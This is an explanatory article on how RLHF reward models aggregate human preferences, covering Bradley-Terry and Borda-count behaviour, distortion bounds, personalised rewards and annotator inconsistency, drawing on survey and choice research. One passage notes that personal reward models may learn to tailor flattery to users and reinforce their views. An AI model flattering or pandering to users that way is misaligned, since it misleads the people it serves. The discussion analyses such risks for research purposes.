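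Other researchers do without a score for each answer. Rémi Munos and colleagues train a model that reads two answers and predicts how often people would prefer the first. They then treat training as a game and look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all by the same margin, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. In the earlier example, where A narrowly beats B and C but B almost always beats C, the solution is to always give A, whereas the Bradley-Terry scores favour B. Researchers studying dueling bandits had defined the same solution by 2015 and called it the von Neumann winner. The drawbacks are that developers no longer have a single number to monitor and that no answer is best when preferences are circular.

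### Can a wrong formula still rank answers well?

Developers can reasonably reply that they only need to find out which answers are better, not predict choice probabilities exactly, and that a wrong model may still get the order right. The pairs in the Oppenheimer experiment support this reply. The simulated annotators violated IIA, but the reward model almost always ranked the popular kind of answer first.

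The delivery game gives them more qualified support. With about 180 judgements or more, the regret and summed-reward models both led to nearly optimal driving. With fewer, the regret model succeeded more often. But Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without them it led to worse driving than moving at random. So the wrong model worked well when it had plenty of data, including clips chosen to offset its weaknesses.

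The voting districts are the clearest evidence against the reply, because people judged them in pairs. Participants chose the more compact of two districts, and other small groups ranked six sets of districts from most to least compact. On new pairs, the simpler version of the human-like model had a loss less than 2 per cent lower than the Bradley-Terry formula's. But its ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with the groups' rankings, compared with 0.16 for Bradley-Terry. This means it put about 81 per cent of pairs in the same order as the groups did, compared with 58 per cent. Six sets are not many, and prior assumptions about how people choose helped the human-like model. Still, a developer who checked only the predictions for new pairs would have seen almost no difference between the two models. A separate check, in which annotators rank a few sets of answers and the developer compares their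 order with the reward model's, would reveal the difference.

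## What is lost when one score stands for many people?

A reward model can go wrong even when every annotator chooses as the logistic formula predicts, because annotators may want different things. Market researchers look for such differences. A laptop maker who learns that 30 per cent of customers hate heavy batteries can sell them a lighter model. Hierarchical Bayes estimates separate part-worths for each respondent, whereas standard RLHF pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward. *PerSPL* (2026) reports that most reward models still work this way.

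Pooling people's choices takes the formula beyond its original purpose. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues point out in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that Luce's theory described how one individual chooses. If several people each follow the Bradley-Terry formula with different scores, a single set of scores generally can't reproduce their pooled choices.

Developers still have reasons to pool. They usually train one chatbot for everybody, and if annotators agree, pooling averages out their mistakes. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) shows that when everyone has the same preferences, a model that distinguishes between people gains nothing and may need more data. The harm from pooling depends on how much people disagree and how strongly each side feels.

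### Mild likes and strong dislikes

Suppose annotators compare a joking answer with a plain one, and everyone values the plain answer at 0. The numbers come from an example in *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025).

| | Share of people | Value of the joking answer | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who mildly like it | 70% | +1 | 73.1% |
| People who strongly dislike it | 30% | −3 | 4.7% |
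| Everyone together | 100% | −0.2 on average | 52.6% |

The joking answer makes people worse off on average, since 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. But it wins 52.6 per cent of the comparisons, so the fitted reward is log(0.526/0.474), or about +0.1, and training makes the chatbot joke more.

The minority can't show how strongly it objects. If its members valued the joking answer at −10 instead of −3, the average would fall to −2.3, but the answer would still win 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, because people who already reject it 95 times in 100 have almost no room to reject it more often. Per person, a small change in the mild majority's feelings moves the pooled percentage over four times as much as an equal change in the minority's, because the logistic curve is steepest near zero. Aouad and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Under a bell-curve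 assumption about the pairs, the pooled fit gives the least weight to the people with the strongest preferences.

The average of −0.2 still rests on the assumption that one unit of value means the same to everyone. People's choices can't show whether that is true. Someone who rejects the assumption can't call +0.1 wrong, but would still need another reason to prefer it.

### Why more comparisons do not help

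In a second hypothetical population, everyone values the joking answer at about 0.1. They also choose it 52.6 per cent of the time, but the average value is positive. If each annotator judges one pair and the developer doesn't record who judged what, the two populations produce the same data. Any method must therefore give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for one of them. A million more comparisons would only make the estimate of 52.6 per cent more precise.

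In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that comparisons can't always reveal a group's average utility when people always choose what they prefer. Shirali and colleagues extended the proof to any model in which the probability of choosing an option is a continuous function of the difference in utility, including the logistic model.

A second answer from each person helps distinguish the two populations. Suppose each annotator judges the pair twice and has forgotten the first answer by the second time. In the uniform population, 28 per cent would pick the joking answer both times. In the divided population, 37 per cent would, because the people who like it keep picking it. Shirali and colleagues use this kind of evidence to correct direct preference optimisation (DPO). Instead of repeating questions, they train a model on pairs of different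 questions answered by the same person and use it to estimate how much people's values differ. The correction is only approximate, but Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that under mild conditions two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole mix of types in a population.

Conjoint researchers have this information automatically, since a survey keeps each respondent's answers together. Barreto and colleagues note that developers could have it too, just by storing an anonymous ID for each annotator with the comparisons.

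Aouad and colleagues offer a method that works without such numbers, provided that people's values are spread symmetrically around the average. The bell curves that economists usually assume in a mixed logit meet this condition. The answer with the higher average value then also wins a majority, so the method uses only which answer most people chose, not the size of the majority. They tested it on simulated people modelled on real users, without enforcing symmetry. The share of pairs on which the fitted reward contradicted the population's average fell from 12 to 8 per cent. The method would not help with the joking answer, which a majority prefers even though its average value is negative.

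### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out what a pooled score measures. If all pairs of answers are equally likely to come up, the score ranks answers by their Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it as a voting rule in 18th-century France:

Borda count of A = the average, over the other answers B, of the share of people who choose A over B.

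Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to Zermelo's ranking of chess players by total wins. This is reasonable in a tournament because all the games measure the same skill. When a "win" means that a person preferred one option to another, and those people have different values, ranking by total wins amounts to holding an election.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups, who read short, medium and long summaries:

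| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary narrowly gets the highest score, even though it has the lowest average value. Its lead would be much larger if people never made mistakes. It would then win two-thirds of its comparisons, and the other two summaries would win 42 per cent each, counting ties as half a win. Group 1 would gain far more from a long summary than group 3 would lose, but each group casts one vote per comparison.

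Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as rewarding broad acceptability over strong support. Its critics say that it favours bland options. One defence is that weighting preferences by their strength would give power to whoever felt most strongly, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn "could be quite dangerous". They also give an example in which counting votes does harm. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but deprives a few of information they need to afford college.

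The Borda count also depends on how often each answer appears in the data. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups disagree about answers A and B, and a third answer makes up 2 per cent of the answers that annotators see. The fitted score puts B first. If the third answer's share rises to 4 per cent, A comes first, although nobody's values have changed. To see how common such reversals might be, the researchers estimated how much political groups valued each possible response to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each response came up could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, and the winner for 136. In chatbot training, these frequencies depend largely on what the language model tends to write.

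Voting rules can also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Under the Borda count, annotators can help their favourite answer by voting against its main rival, even when they prefer that rival to the answer it is paired with. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive, such as picking one annotator at random and following that person's preferences.

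Real reward models can do worse than the Borda count. The Borda result assumes that each answer can have any score, but a network scores all answers with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward built as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer below another even if every annotator prefers the lower-ranked one. This happens when misranking that pair lets the model fit other comparisons that affect the total loss more.

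### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average value a training method can lose in the worst case. They measure this loss by the method's distortion, which is the highest average value any system could achieve divided by the average the method achieves. In their model, each person assigns each answer a value between 0 and 1, and a number β sets how strongly people's choices respond to differences in value. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3 per cent of the time.

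If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best method might deliver only 40 per cent of the possible value. To see why, suppose one person in ten values answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other nine value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.044. A's average value is 0.1, and each other answer's is about 0.04. But one person's strong preference for A exactly offsets nine people's weak preferences against it, so every comparison splits 50–50. Because the comparisons don't distinguish between the answers, a method choosing from a long list will almost certainly miss A.

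RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, its distortion can't exceed the square of the formula above (6.4 at β = 5), and its worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large. With the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially with β. Munos and colleagues' method, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, has the best possible guarantee with or without the penalty. The results without a penalty also apply to Arena's chatbot ranking, since the site fits RLHF's preference formula to votes from visitors with very different needs.

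Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from an unusual mismatch, in which annotators mostly judge answers that the starting model hardly ever writes. They analysed a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores. When annotators judge the starting model's own answers, this version's guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible. Its loss stays relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Lambert's advice to collect comparisons of answers from the model in training therefore also gives some protection against this loss.

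These guarantees concern the average over all users, which can be high even when a small group does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) therefore examines whether one system can meet the best guarantee for many overlapping groups at once.

### Remedies with older relatives

The simplest remedy keeps one model for everyone but gives each answer a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this in two ways. In one of them, each answer has a mean m and a spread s, and the chance of choosing A over B is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below

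(mA − mB) / √(sA² + sB²).

This is Thurstone's 1927 law with unequal fluctuations, before its simplification to Case V. The researchers' other version gives each answer a histogram of possible scores. They trained both versions on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without labels showing which comparisons were which. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of these prompts. The histogram version did so for 13 per cent when the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the standard model. The range shows that people disagree about an answer, but not which people hold which view.

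Marketers often use latent-class models, which assume that the population contains a few hidden segments, each with its own part-worths. The models estimate these segments together with each respondent's chance of belonging to them. Some developers of reward models similarly fit one reward to each cluster of annotators. *P-GenRM* (2026) groups users around shared prototypes. With 50 prototypes, its accuracy at predicting individual choices rose from 72.7 to 74.3 per cent on data from Chatbot Arena and from 65.3 to 67.5 per cent on PRISM. Adding more prototypes brought no further gain. A developer with several rewards still has to decide how to use them. The options Halpern and colleagues list are showing several answers, merging them into a consensus statement, matching each user to a reward, and picking a reward at random each time.

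Barreto and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, give every person a separate reward made from shared parts:

reward for this person = w1 × f1 + w2 × f2 + ...

A network learns the features f from everyone's comparisons, and each person has their own weights w. Matrix factorisation has the same structure, with films instead of answers. But the network computes the features from the text, so it can score an answer that nobody has judged. For a new user, the program keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, using the same logistic regression as a basic conjoint study.

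*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) is closer to GroupLens, a 1994 news recommender. It describes a new user as a weighted mixture of earlier users and predicts the new user's choices from theirs. The weights come from the new user's answers to a few questions, each chosen to reduce uncertainty as much as possible, as in adaptive conjoint surveys.

A weighted sum fits people badly if they want more of something only up to a point, like the readers who prefer medium summaries. Psychometricians have had a model for this since the 1950s, when Clyde Coombs proposed that each person has an ideal point and values options less the further they are from it. Suppose a reader's ideal length is i words, and value falls with the square of the distance. The gap in value between summaries of a and b words is then proportional to

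(b − i)² − (a − i)².

A reader who likes 100-word answers best prefers them to answers of 50 or 150 words. A single weight on length can't express this preference, because it can only favour longer answers or shorter ones. PAL, a personalised reward model, instead uses ideal points, which represent what a user likes best, and describes each user as a mixture of a few shared prototypes.

### How many answers a personal reward needs

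If a developer knew which group each person in the joking example belonged to, the chatbot could joke only with those who like it. Its answer would then win about 80 per cent of comparisons with the alternative, instead of 53 per cent. In practice, the program has to learn people's tastes from the few answers each person gives.

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on two datasets. PRISM had 1,287 people with about six conversations each, and the researchers kept half of those conversations for testing. The Reddit dataset had only 40 annotators, but the models could learn from 100 comparisons by each annotator in the training group.

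| Method | Choices predicted in PRISM | Choices predicted in the Reddit data |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| PAL | 61.5% | 64.5% |
| LoRe, which uses shared factors | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| Cai and colleagues' method | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| The same, built on a newer reward model | 65.3% | 69.6% |

With a handful of conversations per person, PAL and LoRe did worse than a pooled reward, which ignores the differences between people. With 100 comparisons, LoRe did slightly better than the pooled reward. Cai and colleagues' method, which resembles hierarchical Bayes, starts everyone from the same weights, chosen so that a small adjustment suits most people. When built on the same underlying model, it beat the pooled reward by only half a percentage point on PRISM and one point on the Reddit data.

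The average also hides large differences between people. Cai and colleagues designed their method to concentrate on the people it predicted badly, but for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users it still predicted only about 38 per cent of choices correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. Part of this is bad luck, since with so few test questions some people will always get low scores. But the other methods did even worse on these users.

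*P-GenRM* reports more encouraging results. Its accuracy on the Chatbot Arena data was 59.8 per cent with one earlier comparison per user, 64.6 with two and 72.7 with three, and a fourth didn't improve it. These figures show how quickly the model learns about a user, but not how far it outperforms a pooled reward.

Other researchers try to use fewer judgements. *PerSPL* adds a shared pool of answers that nobody has judged and has the model predict each user's preferences among them. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses a profile, such as a user's past reviews, instead of comparisons. It matched one established method on three datasets, but the evaluation measured how closely the chosen text overlapped with a reference text, not whether users liked it.

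A few chatbot comparisons from one person reveal less than a few answers in a conjoint survey, because the comparisons may concern a recipe, a tax form and a poem. Barreto and colleagues find that, for a fixed number of comparisons, a developer should recruit as many annotators as possible, ideally with one comparison each, so that the results carry over better to other people. But the developer would then have no linked answers from the same person to show how people differ, so two or three comparisons each may be a better compromise.

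### Should every user have a separate reward?

Personal rewards can serve people badly even when they predict choices well. Halpern and colleagues warn that such rewards may narrow what users read and reinforce the views they already hold. If someone prefers answers that agree with their politics, a personal reward scores agreement as quality. Users also tend to reward flattery, and a system with a record of their tastes can tailor the flattery to them. Pooling can cancel out opposite political preferences, but if most people like answers that agree with whoever is asking, the pooled reward will favor such answers too.

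Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be better when a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For example, a user who dislikes medical warnings may still need one.

But a developer who keeps a single reward still decides whose values count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls the pooled reward a hidden social welfare function, meaning a rule for weighing one person's interests against another's. It adds that DPO has the same problem, because removing the separate reward model doesn't settle whose preferences matter. In the Pell Grant example, well-off families decide what poorer students get to read because they supplied most of the feedback.

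Developers can also change the balance without meaning to. To remove noise, many take a majority vote among annotators before fitting the reward. Halpern and colleagues show that this replaces the Borda count with a voting rule that ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A 51 per cent majority then counts as much as a 99 per cent majority. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority votes can under-represent some social groups. But some of the disagreement that a vote removes may not be about values. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) notes that disagreement can also arise when people have to choose between answers they consider equal.

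Shirali and colleagues favour a compromise for developers who want one chatbot but have enough data about different groups. They would fit a separate reward for each group, average the rewards weighted by group size, and train a single system on the result. In the joking example, this would give the correct average of −0.2. Unlike pooling, this method requires the developer to train and store several reward models. The developer also has to choose the weights openly, and Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight than their share of the population.

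## Do the answers express real preferences?

Pooled rewards, voting rules and personal rewards all assume that each annotator has a preference to report. Survey researchers learned decades ago that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and that how a question is asked can determine the answer.

### Opinions that change at random

The political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times between 1956 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. In 1964 Converse asked whether the others had changed their minds.

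If people had really changed their minds between interviews, their opinions should have changed more over four years than over two. If everyone had a 35 per cent chance of switching sides between one interview and the next, 65 per cent would take the same side in the first and second interviews, but only 54.5 per cent (0.65² + 0.35²) would do so in the first and third. Converse instead found that answers from the first interview predicted those from the third as well as answers from the second did.

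A mixture of two groups would explain this. If 30 per cent of people have fixed opinions and the rest answer at random, half of the rest will match their earlier answer by luck. In total, 65 per cent of people (0.30 + 0.70/2) will give the same answer twice, however long the gap between answers. The mixture almost perfectly fitted responses to a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Converse concluded that fewer than 20 per cent of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The mixture fitted other questions less well. The biographical article *Philip Converse* traces the term "non-attitudes" for such unstable views to an essay of 1970.

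Badly worded questions could also produce unstable answers. To check, Converse picked out people who had raised a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers on it were much more stable, so the question worked for people who had thought about the subject. Many annotators have probably never thought about whether a chatbot should judge a celebrity's character.

### Two bets in two different orders

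People can also contradict themselves systematically. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) used pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. In an example from Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), one bet offered a 97 per cent chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1, while the other offered a 31 per cent chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Both are worth about $3.90 on average.

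Across three experiments, a total of 261 male undergraduates chose one bet from each pair and later priced each bet separately, as a buyer in some versions and as a seller in others. Those who had chosen the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic questioned one student about such a reversal. Bet A gave 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. Bet B gave 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100. The student chose B all three times, but bid more for A (500, 650 and 550 points) than for B (400 each time). If the student really traded on these terms, a dealer could swap B for the student's A, buy B back for 400 points and sell A back for 550, leaving the student with A again and 150 fewer points.

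Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards. The student started from 1,600 and stopped well above A's average value of 385. When people choose between two bets, the odds seem to matter more. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found the reversals outside the laboratory, among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

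In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) concluded from this kind of evidence that people often construct a preference while answering. That violates procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should put the options in the same order. Repeating either question wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the student chose B every time and bid more for A every time. Similarly, a developer who collects ratings and another who collects comparisons could get opposite orders from the same annotators, and neither would notice the problem.

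### Respondents who get what they choose

Survey respondents don't pay for the laptops they pick, so they may choose differently from real buyers. Economists call the difference hypothetical bias. Marketing researchers reduce it with incentive alignment, in which respondents may receive a product based on their answers. In the simplest version, the researcher draws one question at random after the survey, and the respondent gets the product they chose at the price shown. Because any question could be drawn, respondents have a reason to answer all of them seriously.

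In *Incentive-aligned Conjoint Analysis*, Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005) tested incentive alignment on snacks. They fitted a model to people's survey choices and used it to predict choices outside the survey. The actual choice was among the model's top two predictions 36 per cent of the time with incentive alignment and 16 per cent without.

The simple version requires the researcher to have every product in stock, which is impossible if most of them don't exist yet. *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, 2007) describes a version that needs only one real product. The researcher uses the respondent's answers to estimate how much they would pay for it, then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the estimate, the respondent buys the product at that price.

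Suppose a product is worth $150 to someone, and they must buy it if their answers imply a value above its price. If their answers imply $200 and the price is $180, they overpay by $30. If their answers imply $100 and the price is $120, they miss a bargain. Truthful answers avoid both mistakes. In a test with iPod packages, this incentive to answer truthfully substantially improved predictions of what people bought.

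In *A simple mechanism to incentive-align conjoint experiments* (2010), the researcher uses the respondent's answers to rank a list of real products, and the respondent gets the top one. This predicted about as well as the random-price method, and respondents liked it better. *Barter Markets for Conjoint Analysis* also reports that incentive alignment generally improved predictions in tests on three product categories, including some tests done two weeks after the survey.

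### What could an annotator receive?

Annotators usually don't use the answers they judge. A developer could adapt the ranking method to give them a reason to judge carefully. The developer would fit a reward model to one annotator's comparisons, let that annotator ask a question of their own, and use the model to pick which of several chatbot answers they get. Careless comparisons would then lead to worse answers. Annotators might not notice the difference, though, because a reward model fitted to a few comparisons from one person predicts that person's choices little better than one fitted to many people's comparisons.

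A stake also gives people a reason to think harder, but not the knowledge to judge an answer. Someone who receives confident but wrong tax advice may be happy with it until the tax office contacts them about the error. The comparison with a customer fails completely for questions about harm. An annotator who rates instructions for sabotage as harmless will probably never suffer the consequences, and giving the annotator those instructions as a prize would be absurd.

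Developers can pay annotators for agreeing with the researchers, or dismiss those who disagree too often. This rewards annotators for guessing what someone else would say. It makes sense if their job is to apply a written standard, but not if the developer wants to learn what the annotators themselves value.

### A greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers express preferences before working out how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of answer, using examples from PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses from 1 to 100 and sometimes rated the same response more than once.

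| Kind of answer | What one person rated | Ratings | What to do with such answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude them or give them less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
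| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a user's view of people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 | Train on them and allow for disagreement |

The constructed preference is unstable because the neutral reply can seem balanced one day and evasive another. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same chatbot to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine preference.

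The researchers had picked these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depended partly on whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes. A simpler explanation for some of the instability may be that the competing answers changed. PRISM participants saw up to four chatbots' answers to their opening prompt, and the test kept one answer the same but not the others, so a standard greeting may have looked worse when it appeared next to a warmer one.

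In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of seven pairs of similar prompts. The researchers judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. For these, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. In each of the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be more harmful, and people's ratings clearly put the two in the wrong order 8 per cent of the time.

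One person gave a rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. But the average ratings for these two prompts were 80 and 65, so other people may also have seen a difference between them that the researchers considered superficial.

It is hard to tell how common the problem is. For PRISM, the paper reports that 20 per cent of 683 similar pairs were inconsistent, but an appendix reports that 55 per cent of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent at the same similarity threshold.

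### Does filtering remove noise or dissent?

According to the paper's introduction, removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moves the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

The detailed results are weaker. The "highly inconsistent" annotators are simply the half who were more inconsistent than the median annotator. The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. To get the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote. Drawing only from the more consistent half, instead of from everyone, flipped the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11. The paper doesn't show how it gets from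 these counts to 18.6 per cent.

The measure of inconsistency also differs from the one used on PRISM. It is the variance of a person's ratings within one theme, such as privacy, divided by the average variance of random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means knowing the theme doesn't help predict the rating.

Suppose an annotator rates five prompts about privacy at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, by how much damage each could do, and spreads ratings just as widely on every other theme. The ratio is 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Another annotator gives all five prompts 80 because they all mention privacy, and gets a ratio of 0. The filter would remove the first annotator and keep the second, although the first may have read the prompts more carefully.

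This matters because annotators with higher ratios rated prompts as less harmful on average, with a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the harm rating. Some of them may have answered carelessly. Others may reasonably believe that most requests on a sensitive subject are harmless and only a few are dangerous. Removing annotators with high ratios would make a chatbot more cautious, and the developer would be presenting a decision about values as quality control.

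The researchers checked whether inconsistency was related to race, sex, age, education, income or politics, and found almost no connection. So there is little sign that the filter removes a demographic group, though it can still remove a point of view. They leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

Repeating identical questions would be a fairer test. Someone who rates a prompt 20 both times disagrees with the majority but has a consistent opinion, while the developer learns much less from someone who rates it 20 and then 90. Even then, it may be better to discard only the unstable answers than to exclude the person, since the same person can have firm views on medical advice and none on greetings.

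Consistent annotators can still be answering different questions. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each may apply that meaning reliably. Psychologists say a question has measurement invariance if it means the same thing to different groups. They test for this by checking whether people from different groups who are equal on the quality being measured answer the question differently, or by interviewing people about how they understood it. Personalized rewards may help if annotators disagree about values, but if they only understand the instructions differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions.

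### What people say matters and what they reward

Developers can also ask people directly what they want. Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety from 0 to 100. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who ranked a quality higher among their own priorities also gave it more weight when they rated answers.

In their planned test, they used a simple feature of the text to represent each of seven qualities, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. When someone's priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher, a one-standard-deviation increase in the matching feature raised their rating by an extra 0.09 points on average. This effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero and far smaller than the 5.56 points for length.

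The features were poor measures of the qualities, so the figure of 0.09 doesn't necessarily mean that people don't know what they want. The count of numbers and capitalised words used to measure factuality, for example, was almost unrelated to how factual participants found an answer. Chen and colleagues therefore averaged other participants' ratings of each of 21 chatbots' answers for factuality, creativity, safety and other qualities. With this measure, the figure rose to 0.93, meaning that people who cared more about creativity gave somewhat higher ratings to chatbots that others found creative. The effect disappeared when the researchers deliberately paired people's priority for one quality with perceptions of another.

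The second result is less secure than the first. The researchers planned it only as a secondary check, and they added the comparison between the two measures after writing their plan. The new measure also describes whole chatbots, not individual answers, and averaging over many people may make any measure more reliable. Chatbots that scored well on one quality usually scored well on the others. After the researchers adjusted for this general impression of quality, the effect fell to 0.29 but stayed clearly above zero.

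The researchers learned more about specific features from specific requests. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments on other conversations gave less weight to length, even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict how much weight they gave to length. Chatbot developers might therefore learn more from a settings page that asks whether someone wants short answers than from one that asks how much they value helpfulness.

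The researchers also found evidence of lasting individual tastes. On a common scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If tastes follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven consistently prefers shorter answers. Yet when the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights on various features separately for each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations showed that with about six conversations per person, correlations would be about this low even if the tastes were real. Poor repeatability in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that someone has no preference.

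### When an inconsistent answer is still informative

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, though they don't test this. Agreement between annotators offers some support. If people judge independently, they can't on average agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves when judging the same answers again. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time, so under that condition they would repeat their own choices at least that often on average.

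Random utility models also predict that people will sometimes change their answers. If someone chooses A over B 75 per cent of the time, A's Bradley-Terry score is 1.1 higher than B's, and the person will contradict their previous choice 37.5 per cent of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a weak preference can be defensible.

Converse's figure of 13 in 20 has a similar explanation. Suppose everyone leans towards one side and picks it 77 per cent of the time. Then about 65 per cent (0.77² + 0.23²) would give the same answer twice, just as in the mixture of fixed opinions and coin tosses. If equal numbers lean each way, the two explanations predict the same results even with a third yes-or-no answer. After four answers, 39 per cent of the mixed population would have given the same answer every time, compared with 36 per cent of the population with weak preferences.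 Developers usually collect one answer per person, which is too few to tell the two explanations apart.

If people without a preference choose at random, they weaken the measured preference but don't reverse it. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators choose at random and the other 30 choose A 88 per cent of the time. A still wins 61 per cent of the comparisons, although its lead in the scores shrinks from 2 to about 0.5. But people without a preference may follow a habit instead. If those 70 pick the longer answer 60 per cent of the time, and the other 30 pick the shorter one 60 per cent of the time, the longer answer wins 54 per cent of the comparisons. The reward model then learns to favour longer answers, even though the only annotators with a preference tended to prefer shorter ones.

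The evidence on the two sides comes from different tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings of single answers and prompts, many of them greetings or dangerous requests, rather than repeated choices between two answers. The agreement figure comes from trained contractors ranking answers to ordinary instructions, so it is weak evidence about contested values. Ding and colleagues studied snacks, which people can judge by eating them.

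Asking annotators to repeat some comparisons would fill much of this gap at little cost. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5 per cent of 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is too few to judge how consistent any one annotator is. Someone who repeats 80 per cent of their choices in the long run could easily score anywhere from 60 to 95 per cent on 20 questions. But pooling the repeats across annotators would show which kinds of question get stable answers.

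## What happens when the system chooses what people compare?

Repeating a question takes the place of asking a new one. Many researchers instead let a program use each answer to choose the next question. This reduces the number of questions needed, but a careless answer then affects what the program asks later. Recommender systems and chatbots have a similar problem on a larger scale, because people can react only to what the system shows them.

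### Questions that halve the possibilities

Suppose a longer battery is worth somewhere between $0 and $400 to a respondent, and a program offers it for an extra $200. If the respondent accepts, the battery must be worth at least $200, so the program next offers it for $300. Each answer halves the range, and after five answers it is $12.50 wide.

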